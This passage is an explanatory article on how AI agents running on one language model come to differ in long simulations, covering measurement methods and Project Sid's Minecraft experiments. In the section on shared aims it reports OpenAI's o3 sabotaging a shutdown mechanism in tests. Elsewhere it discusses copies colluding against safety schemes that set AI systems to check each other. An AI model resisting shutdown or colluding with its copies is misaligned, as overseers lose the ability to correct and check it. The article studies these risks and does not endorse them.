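# Role and personality differences among AI agents built on one model in long-running simulations

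## Agents built from one model, and why their differences matter

Same-model agents are AI agents that run on the same language model and differ only in the text the model receives. Since 2023, researchers have placed groups of them in simulated towns, game worlds, social networks and small businesses, and run them for hours, days or weeks. The agents begin as copies, but over a run they build up different memories, take on different work and form different relationships, and some come to behave as if they had characters of their own.

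Much of the interest in these differences arises because a company can run a very large number of copies of one model, and people who write about AI risk have long suspected that the copies would act as a bloc. Whether they would depends partly on how alike they stay once each has its own history, and researchers can watch those histories form in a long simulation.

### Weights, context and sampling

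A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Copying a model means copying its weights, so the copies are all the same model.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of text. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further until the model behaves as a helpful and harmless assistant. Post-training also gives the model the courteous, obliging manner that chatbot users know, which is its default character when no one asks for a different one. Developers can shape this character deliberately. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes at length the character the company wants its Claude models to have, and the company uses it in training them. Anthropic also believes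 that training even a narrow behaviour often changes a model's broader understanding of what it is. For example, teaching a model to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation might make it care more about covering itself than about the person. This is a working belief rather than a measured result, but if it is right, every copy leaves training with the same character as well as the same skills.

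A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the finished model as a function that turns an input into an output and keeps no memory of having done so. Anything that has happened since training has to reach the model through its input. This input, called the context, is all the text the model receives before it produces its next output, including instructions, the conversation so far and any notes a program has added. A chatbot can follow a conversation only because software sends the earlier turns back to the model each time it replies.

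Identical weights and identical context still do not guarantee identical output, because the software usually draws the next token at random. The model gives each candidate token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *T* is the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one. Near zero, the model almost always picks the top-scoring token. Suppose an agent at an ordinary temperature has a 60% chance of going to the market this morning, a 30% chance of visiting a neighbour and a 10% chance of staying in. Two copies with the same context will make the same choice with probability 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01, or 46%. The chance that they match on ten such choices in a row is about 1 in 2,400. Many real choices are more lopsided, but chance alone still produces some divergence.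 A researcher who finds that two copies differ has to ask whether they differ by more than chance would produce.

### The agent loop

A model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, a programmer wraps the model in code that van Duijn and colleagues call the harness, and the harness runs the model in a loop. In a typical simulation one turn of the loop goes roughly like this:

1. Observe. The harness describes the agent's surroundings in words: who is nearby, what they have just said, what time it is.
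2. Retrieve. It searches the agent's stored memories and picks out the ones that bear on the moment.
3. Decide. It puts the instructions, the memories and the observation into the context, and the model writes what the agent will do next.
4. Act. The harness carries this out in the simulated world, so that the agent walks, speaks or buys something.
5. Write. It saves the action and its effect as a new memory.

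The retrieval step exists because contexts have a limited size and long ones take more computation to process. In *Generative Agents* (2023), a study of a simulated town, the harness stores every event in a database and retrieves only what is relevant. It also occasionally asks the model to summarise recent memories and stores the summary. *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents* (2023) treats these summaries, or reflections, as a type of memory alongside raw observations. In an example from *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), an agent that has done several things connected with music might store the reflection "I like music", which then guides its next actions. Another agent in the same paper, Sam, does not know a character named Latoya according to his initial description. After the two talk and the harness saves the conversation, Sam knows her, although the model's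 weights have not changed.

A developer could instead keep training the model while the agent runs, so that the agent's experience changes the weights. Van Duijn and colleagues judge this too slow for most applications. It would also turn the agents into different models, so the question of how far copies of one model can diverge would no longer apply.

A made-up case shows how the loop can make two copies of one model diverge. Both run on the same weights in the same small town. One has a seeded persona, written by the experimenters, of a baker who opens a shop at six. The other has no persona, but on its first day another agent steals its money. On the second day a stranger knocks at each door and asks for a bag of flour on credit. For the baker, the retrieval step brings up the shop and its full storeroom, and the model writes a friendly reply and an entry in the accounts. For the robbed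 agent, it brings up the theft, and the model writes a polite refusal. Each outcome becomes a memory. By the end of the week the baker has a regular customer who owes it a favour, while the robbed agent has stored the reflection that it is careful with strangers, which will affect how it treats the next stranger.

If the experimenters swapped the two agents' written descriptions and memories, the agents would swap behavior too, apart from random variation in sampling, because nothing else distinguishes them. It is less clear whether they have two personalities. Any copy that had just lost its money might refuse credit, so one could fairly say that the agents share one disposition and have had different luck. They probably also agree and refuse in much the same courteous tone.

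### The argument from shared weights to cohesion

The argument that gives the subject its interest runs as follows:

1. Copies of a model share the same weights.
2. Agents with the same weights have the same dispositions.
3. Agents with the same dispositions have the same aims.
4. Agents with the same aims cooperate.
5. So a large population of copies would cooperate, which would give it an advantage over a group of similar size whose members want different things.

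The question of how copies of one mind might differ predates modern chatbots. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered software copies of human brains. He expected the copies to diverge, but he also described evolutionary pressures that would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. He argued that such groups could override human values but could also help solve global coordination problems.

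Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, explained why cohesion would be so valuable. Large human groups struggle to secure goods that benefit everyone, because each member's contribution is negligible and each does better by leaving the work to others. Minds that shared one goal system would have no reason to do this, so they would lose nothing to defection or to policing it. But Sotala wrote only that minds "might be constructed" this way, and he allowed that copied human minds might cooperate no better than people do now. In both of these early accounts, cohesion requires selection or design in addition to copying.

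Later versions rely more on the copying itself. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists as one advantage of digital minds that duplication could give them well-aligned goals. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in October 2025, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three of its best systems. He counted the result as basically ten minds, whose values would then direct almost everything. That count is right only if a million copies amount to one mind, which is disputed. An argument by Holden Karnofsky has a similar gap. He holds that AI systems with human-like skills, hostile intent and a population on the scale of humanity's would be a problem for civilisation even without superhuman intelligence. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* objects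 that this assumes fluid coordination across the whole population.

Copies of one model can also act cohesively without sharing aims or communicating. *The Pando Problem*, a March 2025 essay named after a grove of genetically identical aspens with a single root system, points out that a copy can use itself to predict the others. If it expects agents built like it to act in a certain way, it has evidence that it will act that way too, and on some theories of rational choice that expectation is itself a reason to do so. The essay supports this with reasoning and analogies, such as the difficulty of staging an honest sword fight between one's own two hands, but reports no experiments.

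Cooperation of this kind would not always be welcome. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls unwanted cooperation between AI systems collusion. It notes that the usual line between explicit collusion and tacit collusion, in which the parties never communicate, may blur for agents that can communicate in unfamiliar ways. A firm that has one copy check another's work is relying on the two not to side with each other, and *The Pando Problem* observes that many safety schemes rely on playing AI systems against each other in this way.

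### Why copies may grow apart

The counter-argument is that an agent's behavior depends on its context and memory as well as its weights, and copies in use do not share contexts or memories. This can weaken the original argument at several points.

Whether copies of one model share their dispositions depends on what "disposition" means. If a disposition is the whole rule that maps any context to an output, copies share all their dispositions by definition, but this tells us little about how any two of them will act tomorrow. If it is a stable tendency that an agent shows in the life it actually leads, the baker and the robbed agent may have come to differ. *The Pando Problem* notes that the same weights behave differently when the opening instruction introduces a wise fairy-tale squirrel instead of a helpful assistant. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that agents with better memories may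 acquire "a unique personality" through experience, though they present this as a possibility, not a finding.

Agents might also have the same dispositions but different beliefs. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on what to count as one AI mind, considers separate conversations in which a model shows the same character. The character has the same skills, temperament and values in each conversation, but no memory of the others. It can hold contradictory beliefs in two conversations at once because it has had different experiences in each. Two honest copies with the same values could then work against each other, each convinced that it was doing right.

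*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, points out that copies with the same aim may not cooperate, because the aim may be indexical, meaning that it refers to whoever holds it. If two copies each want "my shop to make the most money", their aims conflict despite the identical wording, and their similarity only makes them better at anticipating each other. The paper adds that the entity with a coherent set of goals may include a shared memory or context as well as the weights. It also reports evidence that may favour cooperation. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial experiments. In a variant, the prompt told the model that the machine held its only copy, and the paper takes this variant as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern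 to their copies. These experiments tested whether a model would resist its own shutdown, so they are weak evidence of how copies would treat each other when they want the same coins.

These differences do not rule out cohesion, because copies could differ in many habits and still agree about everything important. A baker and a tailor can have very different days and vote the same way. The argument against cohesion holds only if the differences extend to the agents' aims, or at least bring agents into conflict, and whether they do is a factual question.

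### Where researchers look for an answer

Long-running settings come in four main kinds. In simulated towns, agents with homes and daily routines meet, talk and make plans. In game worlds, they gather materials, build and trade, as in Project Sid, which put large groups of agents into Minecraft. On agent social networks, they post and reply to each other. In real small businesses, they handle stock, prices and customers with actual money. In Project Vend, for example, Anthropic had its Claude model run a small shop.

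Different kinds of simulation provide evidence about different parts of the argument. In all of them, experimenters ensure that the agents share weights by running every agent on one model. Simulated towns are mainly useful for studying dispositions, because a researcher can assign written personas, withhold them, or remove the agents' memory and see which differences remain. Social networks are also useful for studying dispositions, particularly whether agents that read one another's posts grow apart or settle into a common manner. Game worlds let agents choose work and take sides, so researchers can study their aims. Any setting with scarce goods or unequal rank tests whether agents cooperate when doing so means giving something up.

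Businesses run by agents also provide evidence about cooperation, but it is hard to interpret because the owner usually tells every agent to make a profit. Many game worlds have the same problem. If the agents cooperate, the instruction may explain it as well as their shared weights do. If they quarrel, it may be over how to carry out an order that neither of them chose.

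## What counts as differentiation and how it is measured

Researchers use words such as "specialisation" and "individuality" for both small and large differences between agents. Two agents may differ only in their notes about the same town, or they may disagree about whether to cheat a neighbour. Either difference counts as differentiation only if it lasts and is larger than random sampling alone would produce.

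### Five layers of difference

Agents can differ in their memories, roles, relationships, and personalities, and in their values and choices. A difference in one of these does not imply a difference in the next.

Memories diverge first. Two agents may have the same job fishing from a pier, but one has notes about a storm and the other has notes about a stolen rod. Any two agents with a memory store will differ like this within minutes, so different memories alone are weak evidence of differentiation in role or personality.

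A role is a recurring kind of work or social position. A miner and a farmer have different roles, but their relationships match if both trade with the same four neighbours on the same friendly terms.

An agent's relationships are whom it deals with and how it regards them. One agent's notes may describe Bob as a friend and another's as a cheat, because Bob repaid the first and robbed the second. If both agents still greet strangers with equal warmth and forgive debts equally often, they have the same personality but different histories with Bob.

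Personality is a stable tendency in how an agent speaks, judges and acts. A blunt agent that argues over every plan has a different personality from a chatty one that praises every plan. The two may still have the same values and make the same choices, such as voting for the same tax and refusing to steal from the common chest.

The last layer is values and choices. Two agents with the same trade, friends and manner could still disagree about whether to lie to protect the village. Only this kind of difference bears directly on the claim that copies of a model share aims.

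A simulation from biology gives a clear case of roles without personalities. In *Resource sharing is sufficient for the emergence of division of labour*, Kreider, Janzen and colleagues (2022) simulated groups of 100 identical animals that all followed the same rule throughout. Each one foraged when its nutrition ran low and otherwise did other work, called nursing. When foragers kept all their food, every animal alternated between the two tasks. When a returning forager shared its food equally with a nurse, the forager soon grew hungry again and the nurse did not, so each tended to repeat its task and specialists appeared.

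Kreider and colleagues also describe a way to tell such specialists from animals that differ inherently. A researcher moves a forager to a new group and equalises everyone's nutrition. An inherent forager will tend to forage again, while one that feedback made into a forager will show no such tendency. In a simulated town, an agent's memory plays a role roughly like nutrition's, so the equivalent test would be to clear the memory and move the agent to another town.

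### Role entropy and its blind spot

Project Sid measured how its Minecraft villages divided into roles with entropy, a quantity from information theory. If *p*ᵢ is the share of agents in role *i*, then

*H*(*R*) = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Entropy is zero when every agent holds the same role and highest when agents are spread evenly across all roles.

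If 30 agents split 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3 over five roles, the shares are 0.333, 0.267, 0.167, 0.133 and 0.1. These contribute 0.528, 0.509, 0.431, 0.388 and 0.332 bits to the Shannon entropy, which totals about 2.19 bits. Five equally full roles would give log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, so this group is nearly as varied as five roles allow.

If every agent drew a new role each minute, with those same shares as the odds, the village would still have an entropy of 2.19 bits over an afternoon, although no agent would have specialised. Entropy depends only on the share of agents in each role, not on which agents they are. Project Sid also plots each agent's role over time, so readers can see whether agents keep their roles.

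Mutual information supplies it as a number. It measures how much knowing which agent one is looking at reduces the uncertainty about its role:

*I*(*A*; *R*) = *H*(*R*) − *H*(*R* | *A*)

The last term, the entropy of role given the agent, is the average uncertainty about an agent's role once we know which agent it is. If agents never change role, it is zero. If they redraw their roles every minute, knowing the agent does not help predict its role, and the term equals the entropy of role.

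| Behaviour of the 30 agents | *H*(*R*) | *H*(*R* given agent) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps one role | 2.19 | 0 | 2.19 |
| Each redraws its role every minute | 2.19 | 2.19 | 0 |
| Each spends half its minutes in a role of its own and redraws in the other half | 2.19 | 1.67 | 0.52 |

In the bottom row of the table, agents spend half their time in their own roles, but mutual information is less than a quarter of its maximum, so it does not rise in proportion to that time.

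The measure needs many observations of each agent. If a researcher records each agent's role only once, the records show no variation within any agent, and the measure comes to 2.19 bits even for the village that redraws roles. With ten records per agent, that village would still score roughly 0.3 bits on average. To correct for this, the researcher can shuffle the agents' names among the records many times, recompute the measure each time, and count only the excess over the shuffled values.

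Biologists have faced the same problem with social animals. In *Quantifying division of labor*, Gorelick and Bertram (2007) argued for indices calculated from the full table of individuals against tasks. *Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists*, a study of wasp colonies, uses indices of this kind and reports separately how well the individual predicts the task and how well the task predicts the individual. The two can differ a lot. In the stable village, knowing an agent's name is enough to identify its role, but knowing that an agent is a farmer only narrows its identity to ten agents.

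A simpler index measures only how often individuals repeat a task. *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model* defines it for two tasks as *D* = *q* / (*p*₁² + *p*₂²) − 1, where *q* is the average probability that an individual does the same task twice in a row and *p*₁² + *p*₂² is the probability that it would do so by chance. Random choice gives 0, constant alternation gives −1 and full specialisation gives +1. Kreider and colleagues' animals scored −1 without sharing and about 0.6 with equal sharing. Because *D* compares consecutive moments, it can be high for agents that hold a job for a day and then swap, whereas their mutual information over a month would be low.

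### Telling agents apart by their text and their scores

Agents can differ in their writing as well as their roles. One way to measure differences in writing is to train a classifier on part of each agent's text and test whether it can identify who wrote the rest. With 30 agents that write equally often, guessing succeeds one time in 30, so a much higher rate shows that the texts differ. The test texts should come from later days than the training texts, because otherwise a single conversation may be split between the two sets.

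A related method uses embeddings instead of a classifier. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar content have embeddings that are close together. A text's silhouette score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, where *a* is its average distance from the same agent's other texts and *b* is its average distance from the texts of the nearest other agent. Scores approach 1 when each agent's texts form a tight, separate cluster and are near 0 when the clusters overlap.

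Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, used this score on six agents that ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks. In the text that agents wrote unprompted, separability rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then settled well above its starting level. In the agents' shared chat it stayed near zero throughout. Two of the agents ran on Claude, two on Gemini, one on GPT and one on Gemma, so the result cannot show that copies of one model diverge. Masumori and colleagues caution that the embedding reflects content, so the score measures what the agents were concerned with rather than a stable personality. The same caution applies to classifiers, since one that identifies the baker by the word "flour" has detected a role, or perhaps only a memory. Asking every agent the same question, on a subject remote from their work, comes closer to measuring personality.

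Where a trait comes as a score, researchers can split its variance, the average squared deviation from the mean, into a part between agents and a part within each agent:

share between agents = between-agent variance / (between-agent variance + within-agent variance)

Suppose 30 agents each answer on 20 occasions, and a rater scores the warmth of each answer out of 100. If the agents' true averages have a standard deviation of 4 points, and each agent's answers vary around its average with a standard deviation of 8, then differences between agents account for 16 / (16 + 64), or 20%, of the variance. Knowing which agent is answering would help only a little in predicting the warmth of its next answer. Even if all 30 agents were identical, their averages over 20 answers would have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, which a careless analysis could mistake for real differences.

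*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports a split of this kind for seven models. Each model played a person with low, moderate or high signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), or no one in particular, in 50 separate runs per condition, and then filled in an ADHD questionnaire. The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance, the choice of model for 0.3%, the format of the prompt for 0.5%, and everything else, including sampling, for 6.8%. The persona's share was so large partly because the researchers had set the personas far apart, with average scores of 1.2 for the low persona and 29.0 for the high one on a scale that ends at 36. The share would presumably be much smaller for agents that start without personas.

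A useful check for differences in values is often whether agents keep the same rank order across contexts. For example, if one agent rates loyalty higher than another does in a chat about food, it should still do so in a chat about politics. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) measured this as the correlation between simulated characters' value scores in different contexts. Every model was less stable than humans are, even though the comparison favoured the models. Those models are now old, but a claim that agents have developed different values would have to pass the same test.

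### Baselines

These numbers mean little without a baseline. The easiest way to get one is to copy an agent's saved state, ask both copies the same question, and treat the difference between their answers as noise. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) saved every agent's complete state at scheduled checkpoints and tested copies outside the simulated world so that testing could not affect the run.

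For questionnaires this noise can be tiny. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) gave a questionnaire to the same simulated patients in 50 independent runs, and all 50 answers were identical for 30% of the combinations of item and condition. In a long run, however, a small chance difference can grow because the agent's memory carries it forward. Even a difference that began by chance counts as differentiation once a copy made from the agent's saved state behaves like that agent and unlike its neighbours.

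Repeated runs help show whether an agent's role comes from its starting conditions or from events during the run. If agent 7 becomes a miner in every run, the cause is something it started with, such as its persona or its distance from the quarry. If it is a miner in one run and a guard in the next, and keeps the same job throughout each, the cause is what happened in that run. Alisch and colleagues ran one world ten times for this purpose. To judge whether particular pairs of agents repeatedly paired up, they compared the observed friendships with reshuffled ones that preserved each agent's number of partners, since two sociable agents would often pair up anyway.

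Claims that social interaction makes agents differ can be tested against agents that never interact. *Project Sid* (2024) placed 25 agents too far apart to meet and told them all to explore and gather items. After half an hour, some had fewer than five kinds of item and the best had 30 to 40, mainly because some had started in resource-rich areas and others in caves. A study that found the same spread among agents in a village would therefore be wrong to attribute it to conversation.

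### Personality questionnaires

Researchers most often measure the personality layer with the Big Five inventory, which scores openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Language models readily complete it, but it is doubtful that their scores mean the same thing as a person's.

Recent personality tests of language models give consistent results when repeated under the same conditions. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about habits that language models have, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers fell into five stable traits, and correlations between repeated administrations were at least .965, where 1 is perfect agreement. *PTCBENCH* (2026) also found steady Big Five scores under neutral conditions,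 but the scores shifted substantially when the context changed, especially in AutoGen, a framework for building agents.

Personality scores depend considerably on how the test is worded. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports that scores vary widely over repeated measurements and change with the phrasing of the items. *CAPE* (2025), a framework for personality tests, treats the wording and order of the answer options, the instruction, the phrasing of the item and the temperature as separate sources of inconsistency, and also lets earlier answers influence later ones. Contreras compared direct statements with short scenarios about the same tendencies and found that the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders. Even with a persona, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' moderate ADHD character averaged 21.1 when the prompt described it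 in prose and 15.1 when the prompt gave the same traits as ratings. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) suggests that researchers may be practising "prompt archaeology", eliciting whatever response the wording happens to trigger. These findings are compatible with high repeatability, because a model can give the same answer to one wording every time and a different answer to another.

The weakest link is between how models describe themselves and how they behave. Contreras had 151 people rate samples of the models' ordinary replies and compared the ratings with the models' self-descriptions. The average correlation was .09, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Raters found some models more guarded than others, but these were not the models that described themselves as guarded. Only wordiness showed a moderate correlation, at .40, and that estimate was uncertain because the sample had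 only 25 models.

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether the Big Five is too broad to predict specific behaviour. Even in humans, its correlations with particular acts seldom exceed .20. They gave 11 models four tasks, on risk-taking, flattery, honesty and implicit bias. Before each task, the models answered either Big Five items or questions about the behaviour the task would measure. The Big Five answers did not predict behaviour on the tasks, but the answers to the specific questions predicted it well within a single conversation, with an average correlation of .40 excluding the bias task. On the bias task, models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more of them.

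When the questionnaire and the task were given in separate conversations, the link between answers and behavior fell from .47 to −.07 for flattery, but only from .67 to .53 for honesty. With all tasks pooled, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link. Kocielnik and colleagues infer that the earlier answers had influenced behavior on the flattery task because they were still in the context. For most models, a questionnaire may therefore partly create the consistency it seems to measure.

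Adding personas usually made models' self-descriptions more consistent between conversations, but it did not make any model act as it described itself. A town of agents with written personas could therefore produce 30 distinct profiles even if the agents acted much alike.

It is too early to dismiss questionnaires. Contreras compared different models, whereas agents in a simulated town share a model and differ in memory. Because memory affects both their answers and their actions, the two might match more closely. But the answers might also only repeat what is in memory, since an agent whose memory contains "I am careful with strangers" will probably report being cautious. Either way, differences in scores, such as the Myers-Briggs differences found among agents given no persona, need support from the agents' actions.

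### When one model labels another

Hundreds of agents write too much text for people to read in full, so researchers often use another language model to read it. Project Sid, for example, used GPT-4o to infer agents' roles from rolling sets of their stated goals, and acknowledges that more than one role label sometimes fits.

This kind of ambiguity distorts the measures. If two roles fit every agent equally well and the labeller picks between them at random each time, the entropy of role given the agent is one bit even though no agent has changed what it does. Mutual information then understates how specialised the village is. A labeller that sees the agents' names or personas can also overstate specialisation, because it may label an agent described as a farmer "farmer" regardless of what the agent does.

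Language models used as labellers may also share biases with the models they judge. For the trait Contreras calls responsiveness, roughly how engaged and adaptable a model is, models' self-descriptions correlated .53 with ratings from three language-model judges but only .18 with ratings from humans who saw replies from the same pool. Controlling for length and formatting did not remove the link. The result rests on one test that only just reached significance (p = .04), and Contreras treats it as suggestive. If it holds up, a study that checks agents' self-descriptions against a model's labels could find agreement that human ratings would not support.

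Model raters can nevertheless do well on clear cases. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues asked five psychologists to score 20 of their stories for signs of ADHD. Agreement between the average human rating and the average model rating was .95, though with so few stories the true figure could be as low as .57. Agreement among the model raters themselves fell as conversations went on, from .83 after six turns to .69 after 18, which suggests they may be less reliable in simulations that last for days.

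Some precautions take little effort. Researchers can fix the list of roles in advance, hide names and personas from the labeller, run it twice on the same transcript to see how often its labels differ, and have people label a sample. In a game world, they can also compute mutual information directly from logged actions, such as blocks mined or seeds planted, without using the labeller.

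## Division of labour and group loyalties in Project Sid

A group specialises when its members settle into different recurring kinds of work, as when some villagers farm and others mine. Agents with different jobs can still have the same aims. A faction is a group that pursues its own aim against another group. Neither specialisation nor factions require differences in personality, since Kreider and colleagues' identical animals specialised, and two groups of farmers with the same personalities could still fight over a field.

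Specialisation usually helps a group cooperate, whereas factions would split it, so the difference matters for the argument that copies of one model would act as a bloc. Project Sid produced evidence on both. The start-up Altera, led by the neuroscientist Robert Yang, ran it in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials, craft tools and build. The agents ran mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### How the agents work

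The agent loop described earlier does one thing at a time, so an agent that is busy planning cannot answer a neighbour. The agents in *Project Sid* avoid this with a design called PIANO (Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration), which runs ten modules at once. The modules handle functions such as memory, goals, speech and physical skills, and all of them read and update a shared record of the agent's state. Yang explained in an interview with Mitchell (2025), *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world*, that modules of this kind are mostly one language model with different prompts, such as one for what to say, one for how to move and one for what a neighbour is probably thinking. The modules pass their answers to each other as text.

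Modules that work at the same time can contradict each other. In the developers' example, Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. Abby's speech module has her agree to give him one while her action module sends her off exploring, and Bob then tries to mine with a pickaxe he does not have. PIANO handles this with a cognitive controller, the only module that makes high-level decisions. The controller decides what to do from a filtered selection of the shared record, then sends its decision to the other modules so that the agent's words match its actions. The developers choose what the filter lets through, and they note that always letting social information through could make agents very sociable. How much agents attend to one another is therefore partly a design choice.

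The social-awareness module keeps a summary of what each of the other agents seems to be doing and feeling. In one test, a chef with a limited supply of food was among four hungry characters who liked him to different degrees, and he gave more to those he believed valued him.

In a larger test, 50 agents with different written personalities lived together for four hours. The researchers compared how likeable each agent's written traits made it with how the other agents came to regard it. Among agents that at least five others had formed an opinion of, the correlation was .81 with the social modules and .62 without them. A one-point difference in written likeability, on a ten-point scale, shifted other agents' opinions by 0.37 points with the modules and 0.16 without. The modules therefore strengthened both dislikes and friendships. Because the experimenters wrote the personalities, though,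 this is weak evidence about whether copies without personas would come to dislike each other.

### Thirty identical villagers

The specialisation experiment removed those written differences. The researchers placed 30 agents in one village for 20 minutes and ran the simulation three times. Every agent had the same two traits: it was independent and preferred to work alone, and it let others know what it was doing. The agents all had the goal of surviving together and creating an efficient village, and the same memories of where to find the town hall, a pasture, a forest, farmland and a cave full of ore.

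Every five to ten seconds, each agent's harness prompted the model for a "social goal", a smaller aim that would serve the village. The prompt contained the village's goal, the agent's traits, its current subgoal and a summary of what other agents were doing. GPT-4o later inferred roles from successive sets of five social goals, so it classed an agent as a farmer if the agent repeatedly wrote that it would focus on farming to secure the food supply.

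Agents in the villages took on roles including farmer, miner, engineer, guard, explorer and blacksmith. They mostly kept these roles through the run, though some switched. One began by farming and breeding animals, then turned to gathering wood, stone and iron. The researchers give no single figure for how often agents changed roles.

The agents' actions in the game broadly matched their role labels. Artists picked flowers, farmers gathered seeds and prepared land, guards crafted fences, and fishers crafted rods and boats. Most actions were largely confined to one role. This is better evidence than the labels, because an agent could keep saying it was a farmer while doing something else. However, the researchers scaled the counts both within and across roles, so an action that only two or three agents ever performed can look characteristic of a profession. They also say in one place that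 the analysis covers three simulations and in another that it covers one.

The short run limits what "persistent" can mean. The developers equate four hours of play with 12 in-game days, so a villager that farmed throughout the 20-minute run farmed for one in-game day.

### What happened without social awareness

The researchers then removed the social-awareness module. Without it, agents could not build profiles of one another and did not specialise. Their roles were similar, and individual agents did not stick to them.

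The way the agents are prompted could explain this result. Suppose 30 copies of the model receive the same description of the village and the same goal. Most will probably have the same first idea, perhaps to secure the food supply, and without information about the others, each copy has little reason to choose anything else. Once an agent's prompt also includes a summary of what its neighbours are doing, and eight of them are already farming, mining becomes a more sensible choice. On this account, copies of the same model diverge because each responds to what the others are doing, which is a form of coordination and gives no reason to expect their aims to drift apart.

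Agents may choose different jobs through one mechanism and keep them through another. The prompt for social goals told each agent to keep its current subgoal unless it had none or had already achieved it. A goal such as farming for a stable food supply is never finished, so an agent that once wrote it down had been told to continue with it. The labelling also makes roles look more persistent, since overlapping sets of five goals share most of their text and will tend to get the same label. Project Sid does not make clear whether the ablated agents still received the instruction. If they did, it was not enough on its own to hold an agent in a role. Running the experiment with social awareness but without that instruction would show how much of the persistence came from the agents.

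The prompt also told agents "Do NOT choose to be a builder", presumably because they lacked the spatial reasoning to put up buildings. Builders still appear among the roles in the analysis of actions. Either some agents ignored the instruction or GPT-4o used the label for something else. In both cases, the labels are less precise than the list of professions suggests.

### A martial village and an artistic one

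To test whether roles would follow a society's purpose, the researchers changed only the community goal and kept traits and remembered locations the same. One set of villages aimed to build a military society with advanced technology and strong defences, and another aimed to build an artistic village with thriving culture and architecture. Scouts and strategists appeared only in the military villages, and curators and collectors only in the artistic ones.

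The experiment clearly shows that one sentence in the context can change which jobs a population of copies takes up. It is weaker evidence that the villages developed their own characters, since the experimenters wrote the sentence and the jobs follow from it fairly directly. A scout, for example, is probably an obvious role in a military society. The researchers also did not put a military village next to an artistic one, so the experiment could not show whether agents with different goals would come into conflict.

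### Three influencers and a tax

The tax experiment used 25 ordinary agents (which the paper calls constituents), three influencers who wanted taxes either raised or lowered, and one election manager in a remote spot. Unlike the 30 villagers, the constituents started with different occupations, which the experimenters had assigned.

Each run lasted 20 minutes and had two halves:

1. In the first ten minutes, a constitution set the tax at 20%. Every two minutes the agents received a signal to put that share of their possessions in a community chest, and they had 20 seconds to do it.
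2. Five minutes in, the constituents and influencers gave their opinions of the constitution. The election manager turned these into proposed amendments, and the constituents voted.
3. At ten minutes, every agent received the updated constitution, and five more tax collections followed.

Before the vote, constituents paid about 20% in tax, as the law required, although there were no police to make them pay and the influencers were already campaigning. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the constituents voted to cut the rate to between 5% and 10%, and average payments fell to 9%. With pro-tax influencers, payments rose. The researchers repeated each arrangement four times, and payments moved in the direction the influencers wanted.

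In one control, the researchers froze the constitution, so agents could complain about the tax but their votes changed nothing. Payments stayed level. The influencers could therefore change what constituents said and how they voted, but what constituents paid depended on the written law. In another control, the researchers removed the social, goal and grounding modules, and payments rose after the amendment whichever side the influencers took. Without those modules, the agents could not reliably pass on political preferences.

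The experiment is a good test of influence but a poor test of faction, because the experimenters wrote the positions of both the pro-tax and anti-tax camps and never put the two in the same run. The anti-tax influencers' descriptions stated that the 20% tax rate was far too high and should be around 5–10%, and the constituents adopted that rate in the run that the researchers report in detail. The pro-tax influencers believed in a rate of at least 25% and thought it extremely selfish not to pay. No influencer faced an organised opponent, and the constituents, who had no persona committing them to either side, followed whichever camp was present.

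Twenty-five agents running on one model followed a rule they had no part in writing, went along with a small minority's campaign to change it, and then followed the new rule. Copies this easy to lead could act as a bloc without sharing any strong aim of their own, and the rule-writers or influencers would decide what the bloc did.

### Six towns and twenty priests

The largest published experiment was a single simulation of 500 agents that ran for two and a half hours. About 200 agents started in six towns and about 300 in the countryside between them. A language model generated a personality for each agent. The developers also tried more than 1,000 agents, but this overloaded the server and agents stopped responding from time to time, so the published analysis uses the 500-agent simulation.

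The researchers first looked for memes, meaning ideas that agents picked up and repeated. They had a language model summarise the agents' goals into themes, such as eco-friendly projects, dance parties and meditation circles, and counted the keywords. Agents in towns produced more memes than agents in the countryside, even after adjusting for population. Different memes were popular in different towns, such as ecology in Woodhaven and pranks in Clearwater.

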